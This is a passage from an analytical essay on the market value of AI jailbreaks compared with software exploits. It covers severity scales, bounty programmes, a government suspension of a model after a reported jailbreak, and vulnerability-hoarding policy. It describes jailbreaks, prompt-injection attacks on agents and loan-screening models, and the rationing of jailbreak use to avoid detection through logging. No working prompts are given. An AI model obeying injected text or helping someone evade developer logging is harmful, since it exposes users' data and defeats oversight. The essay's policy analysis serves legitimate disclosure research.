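The formula for the value of a secret flaw, V = v / (r + λ), gave about $4.1 million for an exploit that earned $1 million a year and lasted 6.9 years on average. Suppose a jailbreak also earns $1 million a year, with the same discount rate of 0.1, but lasts 30 days on average. A year has about 12.2 periods of 30 days, so λ is about 12.2. V is then $1 million divided by 12.3, or about $81,000, which is one-fiftieth of the value of the software flaw.

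With a lifetime this short, the discount rate hardly matters, so V is roughly one month's income. The 30 days are an assumption, so the table also shows results for other lifetimes. Its last column gives the yearly value that would make the jailbreak worth $5 million, the bottom of Crowdfense's price range for an iPhone exploit chain.

| Average life | Where the figure comes from | λ | V, if v = $1 million | v needed for V = $5 million |
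|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | The most that forum members expected by 2025 | 52.1 | $19,000 | $261 million |
| 30 days | Assumption | 12.2 | $81,000 | $61 million |
| 42 days | Small families of public prompts in 2023 | 8.7 | $114,000 | $44 million |
| 208 days | Large families of public prompts in 2023 | 1.75 | $539,000 | $9.3 million |
| 6.9 years | Exploits in the RAND study | 0.145 | $4.1 million | $1.2 million |

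A jailbreak that lasts 30 days is worth $5 million only to a buyer who can get about $5 million in value from it in that time. WormGPT's known income was about $16,000 a month, so sellers of chatbots to petty criminals earn far too little to pay that price. A jailbreak that lasts 208 days would need to be worth $9.3 million a year to its buyer, which is conceivable for a government or a large ransomware gang that urgently wanted a capability only one model had.

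The formula treats v and λ as separate, but logging ties them together, because each use both earns something and risks discovery. Let n be the number of uses a year, u the value of each, and d the chance that one use leads the developer to fix the flaw. Let λ₀ be the yearly rate at which the flaw would die for other reasons. Then v is nu, λ is λ₀ + nd, and

V = nu / (r + λ₀ + nd)

V stays below u/d, however large n becomes. Suppose each use is worth $1,000 (u) and has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the jailbreak (d), and that the jailbreak would last six months on average if nobody used it (λ₀ = 2). It is then worth about $83,000 to a buyer who uses it 1,000 times a year (n). At 10,000 uses a year, the value rises only to about $98,000, and it can never reach $100,000.

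Heavy use is therefore a poor way to make money from a jailbreak, which may be why sellers of cheap subscriptions are content with well-known prompts. A jailbreak can be worth more if it is saved for rare, valuable uses. If each use is worth $100,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being discovered, the jailbreak is worth at most $100 million, although a buyer who used it only 20 times a year would value it at about $940,000. The same trade-off applies to software exploits, and governments have reason to ration them too, but a phone's owner is less likely to catch an attack than an AI developer that stores every prompt.

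There is a better objection to my dismissing short-lived secrets than any of these refinements, and it concerns what a buyer takes away.

A developer that fixes a jailbreak can't take back the answers the model has already given. If a buyer spends a weekend with a jailbroken model and gets a working iPhone exploit chain, the chain is still worth millions after the developer fixes the jailbreak on Monday. We can add a term S for the value of what the buyer can extract immediately, so that V = S + v / (r + λ), where S doesn't depend on how long the jailbreak lasts.

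An exploit also has some S, because stolen messages stay stolen, but S could be very large for a jailbreak of a model that can discover exploits. Premise 4 therefore fails for the ordinary jailbreak, whose customers want a service month after month. It may be unnecessary for a jailbreak that yields one extremely valuable answer, but no public case of such a jailbreak has turned up. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon technique was not one.

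### A severity scale that partly opposes the price

Early in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
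- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level the sum gives but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software (the large S in the previous calculation) or if the developer has no way to fix the jailbreak soon.

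In Anthropic's examples of jailbreak ratings, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's caution across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and one that produces a standard database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Another of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that much other software relied on, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high for capability gain. The same finding today would score zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

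A buyer would value capability gain as Anthropic does, and he would also pay more for breadth and ease of use, but they would differ on discoverability. Anthropic gives a technique the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work. Posting a secret jailbreak on Reddit would therefore raise its severity score and reduce its price to nothing.

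Anthropic's choice makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix first, since a public jailbreak can reach thousands of attackers within a day. But a technique with a low score could still find buyers. A jailbreak loses points for being rare and difficult, which is what a broker's customers want, and those customers may be more dangerous than a thousand people on Reddit.

Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar scale in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that it scores four components from zero to three and, like the earlier scale, measures capability gain against whatever else is available and gives easier-to-find jailbreaks a higher score. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises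 against relying on the scale before then.

Mozilla's 0DIN, which pays for jailbreaks, doesn't include discoverability in its scoring. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40 per cent of the score on how many developers and models the technique affects, 30 per cent on how many subjects it works for, and 30 per cent on how dangerous the results are. This is closer to how a buyer would value a jailbreak, though the score is no higher when only the finder knows the technique.

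### The findings most like exploits

Ordinary software flaws in the servers and tools around a model already count as exploits, and this comparison gives no reason to expect them to sell for less. Findings about the models themselves vary considerably in how much they resemble exploits.

| Rank | Finding | What the buyer gets | What limits the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A flaw in downloaded weights that other people run | Control over their AI systems | Operators may add filters or change models |
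| 2 | An agent exploit against a hosted assistant | Access to the user's data and accounts | The developer can fix it centrally and may see it in use |
| 3 | A universal jailbreak of a model far ahead of open ones | Abilities he can't get elsewhere | Fixes, logging and the progress of open models |
| 4 | A jailbreak of a model with good free substitutes | Convenience | The substitutes |
| 5 | A dangerous-capability finding | Knowledge of what a model can do | Telling him is enough to give it away |

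A dangerous-capability finding is the hardest kind to sell because describing it to a buyer gives most of it away. If a tester tells a buyer that a certain model can guide a beginner through a step in growing a pathogen, the buyer can go and ask the model himself. He may still need a jailbreak to get the answer, which would be a separate purchase.

A universal jailbreak of a leading model is closer to a software exploit as a good for sale. The buyer has no free substitute, and few people may be able to make another. But the buyer can use it only through the developer's computers, and its value depends on the model staying ahead of open-weight models, which may catch up within a year or so.

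Agent exploits are more like the iPhone chain because the attacker uses them against someone else. An open-weight model on the buyer's own computer can't read a stranger's e-mail, so free models don't limit the price of these exploits. Other ways of breaking in do limit it, because a buyer who can hire a contractor like i-Soon to open a mailbox won't pay much more to get in through its owner's AI assistant. The developer can still fix a hosted assistant for everyone, but it has to notice the attack first, which is hard because the planted text is mixed in with the ordinary e-mails and web pages the assistant reads.

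The JEV figures suggest how long such a flaw might last if nobody reports it. If 70 per cent of attacks survive each upgrade and upgrades come twice a year, λ is about 0.71 and the average life about 17 months. With v at $1 million, V is then $1.2 million, 15 times the value of the 30-day jailbreak. This estimate relies on one upgrade of one system and leaves out deliberate fixes, so the true value could easily be several times lower.

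Flaws in downloaded weights last longest, because the developer can't recall the copies. This adds very little to the value of a jailbreak, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards without buying one. A lasting flaw is valuable when someone other than the buyer runs the model. Suppose a bank uses an open-weight model to read loan applications, and a finder discovers text that makes the model approve any application. The developer can fix the next version, but the bank has to install it, just as the owner of an old router has to install new software. Thousands of other companies may be running the same flawed version.

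If those companies replace their models every two years on average and nobody reports the flaw, λ is 0.5, and a finding that earns $1 million a year is worth about $1.7 million. The developer never sees the attacker's text because it goes to the bank's computers. A buyer can test the text on his own copy of the model before he pays, but he must have the text to do so, and the seller then faces the same problem Miller did when he handed over his Linux exploit.

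## Reasons to keep a finding secret without selling it

The finder with the malware jailbreak would probably neither sell nor report it, even though nobody paid her to keep it secret. Premise 1, that finders respond to what they gain, fits her well enough if we also count what she could lose.

Our rule for reporting counts the expected bounty (pB), the credit (R) and the cost (C), which should include the risk that the developer closes the finder's account or sues her. The rule also needs another term, F, for the harm she expects if other people overreact to her report. F is in dollars, like the moral cost of selling, and it includes harm to strangers to the extent that she cares about them. Reporting is then worth

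pB + R − C − F

If this is negative, and publishing and selling are no better, she stays silent.

### What a finder agrees to

Testing a chatbot's safeguards may well break its terms of service. In the developer's records, a request for instructions to make a poison looks much the same whether it came from a researcher or a poisoner. A researcher who reports a jailbreak under her own name confirms that the account was hers. If she uses that account every day, she might lose more from a ban than she could earn from a bounty.

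An invitation to a bounty programme removes much of this risk. Anthropic authorises participants in its biology programme to attack its model in return for confidentiality. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They also may not reveal the test questions, how the safeguards work, or who else takes part. Anthropic may keep, share and publish whatever they submit, with no further obligation to them.

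This is stricter than Apple's rule, which lets researchers discuss an iPhone flaw they found once the fix is out. The stricter rule is defensible because a fixed jailbreak may work again after some rewording, and may also work on another company's model. The test questions are sensitive too, because an attacker could learn from them which biological details the company considers most dangerous.

Researchers can object that this secrecy has no end date. Other developers can't check whether their own models have the same weakness, and outsiders can't check the fix. The company whose safeguards failed decides whether the public hears about it.

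Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different information. The exact prompt and the questions can do harm years later, but disclosing that somebody found a universal jailbreak in May and the company fixed it in June seems much less harmful. A rule that kept the prompt secret and released the basic facts after a few months would meet most of the objection.

The confidentiality rule also makes R smaller, and for some people R is the main reward. Suppose a university researcher has a 40 per cent chance of getting Anthropic's full $35,000, and reporting takes $3,000 worth of effort. If she can't describe what she found, R is close to zero and reporting is worth $11,000 to her. If a published paper would add $20,000 to the value of her career and take the same effort, publishing is worth $17,000. She would do better to stay out of the programme and publish, and the developer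 might then learn of the jailbreak at the same time as everyone else.

Access to models can also be a reward. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, the Hacktron researchers who broke into an OpenAI employee's account also hoped to get access to one of OpenAI's more capable cyber models, which have fewer guardrails. A developer can offer this access at little cost to researchers it trusts. But if researchers value access that much, losing it is a serious punishment, and a finder who fears a ban has good reason to say nothing.

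### Promises not to sue or ban

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies' terms of service, and the way companies enforce them, discourage good-faith safety research because some researchers fear being suspended or sued for doing it or releasing the results. They proposed that companies commit to protecting good-faith researchers from both. They thought the companies' own access programmes were no substitute, since the companies choose who gets in.

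Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who follow certain rules. Developers would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows their disclosure rules (the legal safe harbour) and to protect such research from account suspensions (the technical one). To make the technical safe harbour workable, a developer could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, vet researchers, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

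Criminals could claim to be researchers. The proposal partly addresses this by protecting only people who follow the rules, which forbid selling findings. This works better for lawsuits than for suspensions, because a company has months to decide whether to sue but may have only minutes to decide whether to block someone asking about nerve agents. Vetting people beforehand would help with suspensions. It would bring back some of the selection that Longpre and colleagues disliked, but the company would no longer do the selecting.

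Their second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), recommends standard report forms and rules of conduct for people who find flaws, so that developers can reproduce and sort reports more easily. It also recommends that developers accept reports of a much wider range of flaws, with legal protection for those who send them. Because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models, it proposes shared arrangements for passing a report to everyone affected. Such a system could have helped the researcher who accidentally found a universal jailbreak in August 2025, since only some of the affected developers had a way to receive the report.

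Companies have adopted parts of this. Longpre and colleagues noted that OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after seeing an early draft of the first proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many other companies, has since drawn up a standard safe harbour for AI research. It protects researchers only when they test the models of customers that have adopted it.

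All of these measures lower C in the rule. None of them affects F, because a developer can promise not to punish the finder but can't promise how a government will react.

### How Amazon's report reached the government

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with stronger safeguards. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only to a few trusted organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said that 1,000 hours of testing by its own staff and outsiders found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5.

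Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The developer of any flawed product would want a finder to do the same. Amazon also had a strong financial reason to be discreet, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a previously scheduled call with White House officials about something else. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned the jailbreak, and that the officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

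In other accounts, the contact looks less accidental. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report of its findings, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

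These accounts can all be true, since Jassy may have mentioned the jailbreak in passing and Amazon may have sent the details later. But whether the government had asked matters to other finders. If it had, Amazon was partly acting as the government's adviser, which few finders are. If it hadn't, a private report to the developer reached the Treasury Secretary within days because of a conversation about something else.

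### The order of June 12

On Friday, June 12, at about 1 p.m., the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios. Anthropic did not take them down. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes the company as saying that an official directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. The directive, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

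The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export wherever he is. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison, a programmer, had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about every minute, and it stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular leading AI model on national security grounds.

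Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much warning the company had. The Anthropic source told Herrera and Nolan that the company had heard nothing beforehand to suggest the government saw Fable 5 as a threat. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the effort lasted nearly 24 hours. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and both sides had an interest in looking patient.

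### The government's reasons

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest explanation on the record a month later. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a congressional committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that this kind of order didn't require a review by other departments. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

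Officials who spoke anonymously focused more on Anthropic's behaviour. One source told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if it had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials also blamed Anthropic for releasing Fable 5 without waiting for the clearinghouse called for in an executive order of June 2. The executive order set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

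According to Financial Express, Semafor reported that officials thought a group linked to China might already have used the same jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed the suggestion and said the White House had never raised it with the company. If it was true, it would be the best reason for moving so fast, but so far the claim comes only from anonymous officials.

Anthropic's relationship with the government was already bad. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 more organisations than the 111 the government had approved. The report also said the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether national security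 was really behind the order, given the administration's open hostility to the company.

This history partly supports Kessler's claim that the order didn't depend on a phone call. If the NSA already wanted controls, Amazon's report may have been more the occasion for the order than its cause. But the order came the day after Jassy's call, and the unnamed officials talked about how Anthropic had handled the jailbreak. Most likely, the report triggered a decision that part of the government had been hoping to make. A similar report about a company on better terms with Washington might have had no such effect.

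### Anthropic's reasons, and who checked them

Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and that the flaws found with its help were minor, already known, and ones that other public models could also find. Its later tests of weaker models supported this. Anthropic also said that a general standard of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's models have such weaknesses.

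Outside opinion matters because Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties, seems to have been the only outside expert to read the Amazon report before speaking publicly about it. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had made the kind of ordinary defensive requests programmers need a model to answer. She thought the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders.

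Moussouris is well placed to judge, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which she was criticising. But Anthropic chose to show her the report. More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter against the order, and she says her colleagues in that effort hadn't yet read the report. So there is one informed outside opinion, and many people who agreed with it because they trusted it or objected to the order on principle.

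Her prediction came partly true. Anthropic blocked the technique with a new classifier, but this made it refuse harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre tried both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's paraphrase, but if it is fair, it is awkward for Kessler, because he named that same centre when the committee asked who had assessed the risk.

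Senior engineers from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1, after almost 19 days. (S&P Global describes the restriction as only partially reversed. Anthropic says the controls are gone but that it is still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5, which may explain the difference.)

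### What the next finder learns from this

Suppose someone finds another narrow jailbreak in a popular model and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that reporting it would lead to another suspension like the one in June. Anthropic spoke of hundreds of millions of users. If a suspension cost 100 million people $1 each, the total would be $100 million, and the expected harm of reporting would be $1 million.

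If she cares only about herself, F is her own share of this, or one cent. Even if she earns $2,000 a day with the model, losing it for 19 days would cost her $38,000, and a 1 per cent chance of that is an expected loss of $380. If she cares about every user as much as herself, F is $1 million, and no bounty comes close. So fear of an overreaction may silence a considerate finder but has almost no effect on a selfish one. Moral objections to selling also deter the considerate finder more, so she neither sells nor reports, while the selfish one takes whichever offer is better.

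A considerate finder should also count the harm her report would prevent. If the jailbreak could help someone attack a power grid, losing a chatbot for 19 days may matter little by comparison, and she should report it. If it does nothing that a free model can't do, keeping quiet does very little harm. Amazon's finding was of this second kind, according to Anthropic, but it still led to the order. A finder therefore has to guess which kind officials will think hers is.

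Severity scales like Anthropic's could make the guess easier if governments use them. Some of what officials said in June suggests they may not. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, so under that standard any jailbreak could justify an order. Kessler later reminded companies that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme.

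A researcher might hope to keep a finding private by telling only the developer, as Amazon did at first. But Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so a private report to Anthropic may not stay private.

However, the episode gave developers a strong reason to take reports seriously. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which its biology bounty doesn't cover, and said it was forming a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. If the source who spoke to Axios is right that a quick fix would have prevented the order, handling reports faster should lower F as well as C.

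Amazon talked to the government despite having billions of dollars at stake, so it is a poor example of a finder whom fear keeps quiet. But Jassy may not have expected the order, and anyone who makes the same report now will know what happened to his. One engineer told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon employees were joking that their company had "snitched".

### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known jailbreaker goes by Pliny the Liberator and normally publishes what he finds. In June 2026 he announced on X that he had jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that he posted several screenshots and what he said were the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a real jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help.

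Publishing gives Pliny public recognition, which no confidential programme can offer. Thousands of people can see his screenshots and argue about them, and his reputation grows even when the developer says he is wrong. Under Anthropic's rules for its biology programme, he could have told them only that he was a participant. Trim, who gave his guide to the members of a crime forum, also gained a name by publishing. Their audiences and aims differed, but both wanted credit, so they posted openly, where the developer could also read their work.

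According to second-hand accounts, Pliny said on July 24, 2026 that he was holding back a universal jailbreak, partly to avoid more "model bans". He presumably meant orders like the one against Fable 5. If so, he was worried enough about F to withhold a jailbreak, even though he had become famous by publishing them.

He made the claim himself, and a secret jailbreak is much harder to check than a published one. His June post at least gave Anthropic something to dispute. If he had posted a hash, as Miller did, he could have proved later that he had the text in July, but not that it worked. Announcing a secret also brings some credit for very little evidence, so withholding the jailbreak may have hurt his reputation less than it seems.

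Whether Pliny withheld the jailbreak depends on what he told the developer. In coordinated disclosure, a finder reports a flaw privately and says nothing in public until it is fixed. If Pliny did that, his silence on X was good practice. If he told nobody who could fix the jailbreak, he withheld it, even if his reason was public-spirited. His stated fear of a ban is consistent with either choice. Someone with that fear might tell the developer so that it can fix the flaw quietly, or tell no one in case the developer passes the report to the government.

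If he did withhold it, a larger bounty probably wouldn't have changed his mind. He had been giving his techniques away, and money does little to reduce the risk that a government will switch off a model that millions of people use. A clear public rule about when a government would do that might have helped more.

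## Hoarding by governments and AI developers

An intelligence agency may hold many software flaws at once, and an AI developer may know of weaknesses and abilities in its models that no outsider has noticed. Both can withhold more than a person who keeps one jailbreak to herself, and neither needs a buyer to do so.

### How the United States decides which flaws to keep

American intelligence agencies use software flaws to break into foreign computers, but American hospitals and banks run much of the same software. The government therefore has a procedure for deciding, flaw by flaw, whether to tell the vendor. It is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and "equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the decision. The government published its charter in November 2017, which sets out these steps:

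1. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The agency recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to agree or object.
3. If one of them objects, the agencies involved have seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if it can't reach a consensus. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
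5. If the decision is to disclose, the government normally tells the vendor within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board has members from ten departments and agencies, but none from vendors. The CIA and the Defense Department have an obvious use for secret flaws, while Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security have more reason to want them fixed.

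The charter's criteria fall into four groups. The defensive criteria are how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. The board weighs these against the flaw's value for spying or police work and whether the agencies have another way to get the same information. The last two groups cover how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

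The White House argued in 2017 that the country had to keep some flaws secret to act against very capable opponents who might otherwise go undetected. It described these restrictions on disclosure as temporary, but the charter sets no final date, so the board can renew a restriction every year for as long as the flaw works.

The process also has an exception for agreements with foreign or private partners, which can limit what the government may disclose. An agency that buys an exploit under a non-disclosure agreement may therefore have promised the broker not to tell the vendor. The charter doesn't say how often this happens.

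Few figures are public. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, and that vendors had already fixed some of the rest. An unclassified intelligence report later said that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years. The report did not give the number of flaws the government kept. The 91 per cent figure is a poor measure of the risk, because one good chain of iPhone flaws among the other 9 per cent could matter more than everything the NSA disclosed.

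### Peter Williams

The board can control what an agency discloses on purpose, but it can't stop an insider from selling stockpiled exploits. In February 2026 a US court sentenced Peter Williams, an Australian and former general manager at a defence contractor, to 87 months in prison. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. His employer meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies.

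The Justice Department didn't name the broker, but the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) identifies it as Operation Zero, the firm that had advertised $20 million for a chain of phone exploits. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber tools* (2026) names the contractor as Trenchant, part of L3Harris, and quotes the Treasury as saying that Operation Zero had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user".

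Williams signed several written contracts with the broker, each combining a first payment with later payments for keeping the exploits working. A prosecutor put the total at up to $4 million. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, the sum the State Department says he received, so he may have collected only about a third of what the contracts could have paid. Williams was a thief and the broker's customers included the Russian government, but the two sides still used the staged payments that honest sellers use. This is good evidence for Premise 3 in the software trade.

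He also admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million, or 27 times what he received. A thief hasn't paid to develop the exploits, so he can accept a price that would ruin the firm that did. The market price of a finding is therefore a poor guide to how well its owner should guard it. Even if jailbreaks sell for little, an AI developer's staff might still steal and sell its private list of them.

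### Coruna and DarkSword

The same exploit kit can end up with several different users. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit with five full exploit chains and 23 exploits, which worked on iPhones running software from September 2019 to December 2023. The researchers saw three users in turn during 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of the kit against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it in Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency.

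The last group was much less selective than the first. CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* reports an estimate by the phone-security company iVerify that the attack affected at least 42,000 devices. Apple had fixed one of the main flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google's team first saw the kit, but the criminals could still exploit that flaw on phones without the update.

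The kit's spread is well documented, but its origin isn't. The evidence for an American origin has two parts of unequal strength.

The stronger evidence connects Coruna to Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky found on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. Kaspersky (2026) compared the code and is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both, but it does not name a government. Two of Coruna's five kernel exploits were written after the campaign became public, so someone had kept developing the kit.

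The evidence connecting that author to the United States is weaker. The Russian government blamed Washington for Triangulation, and the NSA declined to comment. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) states as fact that the United States built Coruna and that somebody later leaked or stole it. But iVerify told CyberScoop only that it had "some evidence", and its co-founder pointed to elegant code and to comments that reminded him of American insider jokes. A British or Australian author could also have written comments in native English. The evidence makes an American origin plausible but doesn't establish it.

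It is unclear whether Williams was the source of the leak. His buyer was Russian, and he was sentenced a week before the research on Coruna came out, but the Justice Department doesn't say which products his exploits attacked. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it is unclear how Coruna spread, though it suspects a second-hand market.

DarkSword is a better example of several parties using the same secret at once. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes an exploit chain that used six flaws, some of them zero-days. From November 2025, one group used it on people in Saudi Arabia through a website that imitated Snapchat. The Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense used it in Turkey the same month, and one of its customers used it in Malaysia in January. By December, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was also using DarkSword. None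 of these users had exclusive access, even if they had paid for it.

Google's team told Apple about the flaws in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all of them by the release of iOS 26.3. *DarkSword Malware* (Schneier, 2026) notes that a version leaked onto the internet a week after the researchers identified the chain. *New 'DarkSword' Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the leak made attacks on outdated iPhones much easier. There is no evidence that DarkSword came from a government's stock, but it does suggest that people who sell or share exploits are bad at keeping them from spreading.

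### What a leak does to the decision

We can write the board's problem as a rough inequality. Let O be what a flaw is worth to the government in a year, ρ the yearly chance that a hostile party finds it independently, ℓ the yearly chance that it leaks, and H the harm if either happens. Keeping the flaw for another year makes sense only if

O > (ρ + ℓ)H

Suppose O is $10 million, ρ is 5 per cent and H is $150 million. If there is no chance of a leak, the expected harm is $7.5 million, which is less than O, so the government should keep the flaw. Adding a 3 per cent chance of a leak raises the expected harm to $12 million, which is more than O, so the government should tell the vendor. A board that carefully estimates the chance of rediscovery but ignores the chance of a leak by someone like Williams will therefore keep too many flaws.

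The inequality treats each flaw separately, as the process does, but flaws leak in batches. Williams took eight exploits, and Coruna contained 23. A government that holds 100 flaws, each with a 3 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, loses three a year on average, but it usually loses none and occasionally loses most of them. A country may find it much harder to cope with dozens of new attacks in one month than with a few every year.

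EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the NSA, did great damage in 2017 when criminals and spies used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A leaked jailbreak of a hosted model would do less lasting harm, because the developer can block it for everyone at once. A leaked attack on an open-weight model would be more like EternalBlue, because a fix would protect only the users who installed it.

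### Whether a government would keep an AI flaw

The American government has little reason to hoard jailbreaks of American models for its own use. If it wants to use a model without its safeguards, it can ask the developer. Anthropic has promised designated officials expanded early access to its most advanced models. A government that has no leading developer to ask, or has bad relations with Washington, has more to gain from a secret jailbreak of Fable 5, although it would have to send its questions to Anthropic's computers.

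A flaw in a foreign model is a harder case. Suppose a Chinese ministry uses a Chinese company's AI agent, and the NSA discovers a sentence that makes the agent forward its user's documents to a stranger. The NSA could tell the company about the flaw or put the sentence in an e-mail to the ministry.

As with an iPhone exploit, one argument for secrecy is that the flaw gives access to a target that is otherwise hard to reach, and that reporting it would protect an adversary. If the ministry runs the model on its own computers, the flaw may work until the ministry changes models.

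Chinese law strengthens the case for withholding flaws. Since 2021, companies in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. An American agency that reports a flaw to a Chinese vendor may therefore also be telling the Chinese state, perhaps before other users have a fix. If that rule covers flaws in AI agents, disclosing one could give the Chinese state a flaw to exploit.

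The main argument against secrecy is that Americans use Chinese models too. Anyone can download Kimi K2.7 or Qwen, so a flaw that exposes a ministry in Beijing may also expose a bank in Ohio. The same attack might also work on American agents, because jailbreaks and planted text often carry over from one model to another. An agency could warn American developers without telling the Chinese company, but then many more people would know the secret.

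A secret that consists of a single sentence is also unusually hard to keep. Williams had to copy the exploit components and send them through an encrypted channel, but a contractor could just memorise the sentence. Someone else may well discover it independently, too.

The case for secrecy seems strongest when the flaw is in a closed system that hardly anyone outside the foreign government uses. For a popular open-weight model, I expect ρ, ℓ and H all to be high, so the government should normally report the flaw.

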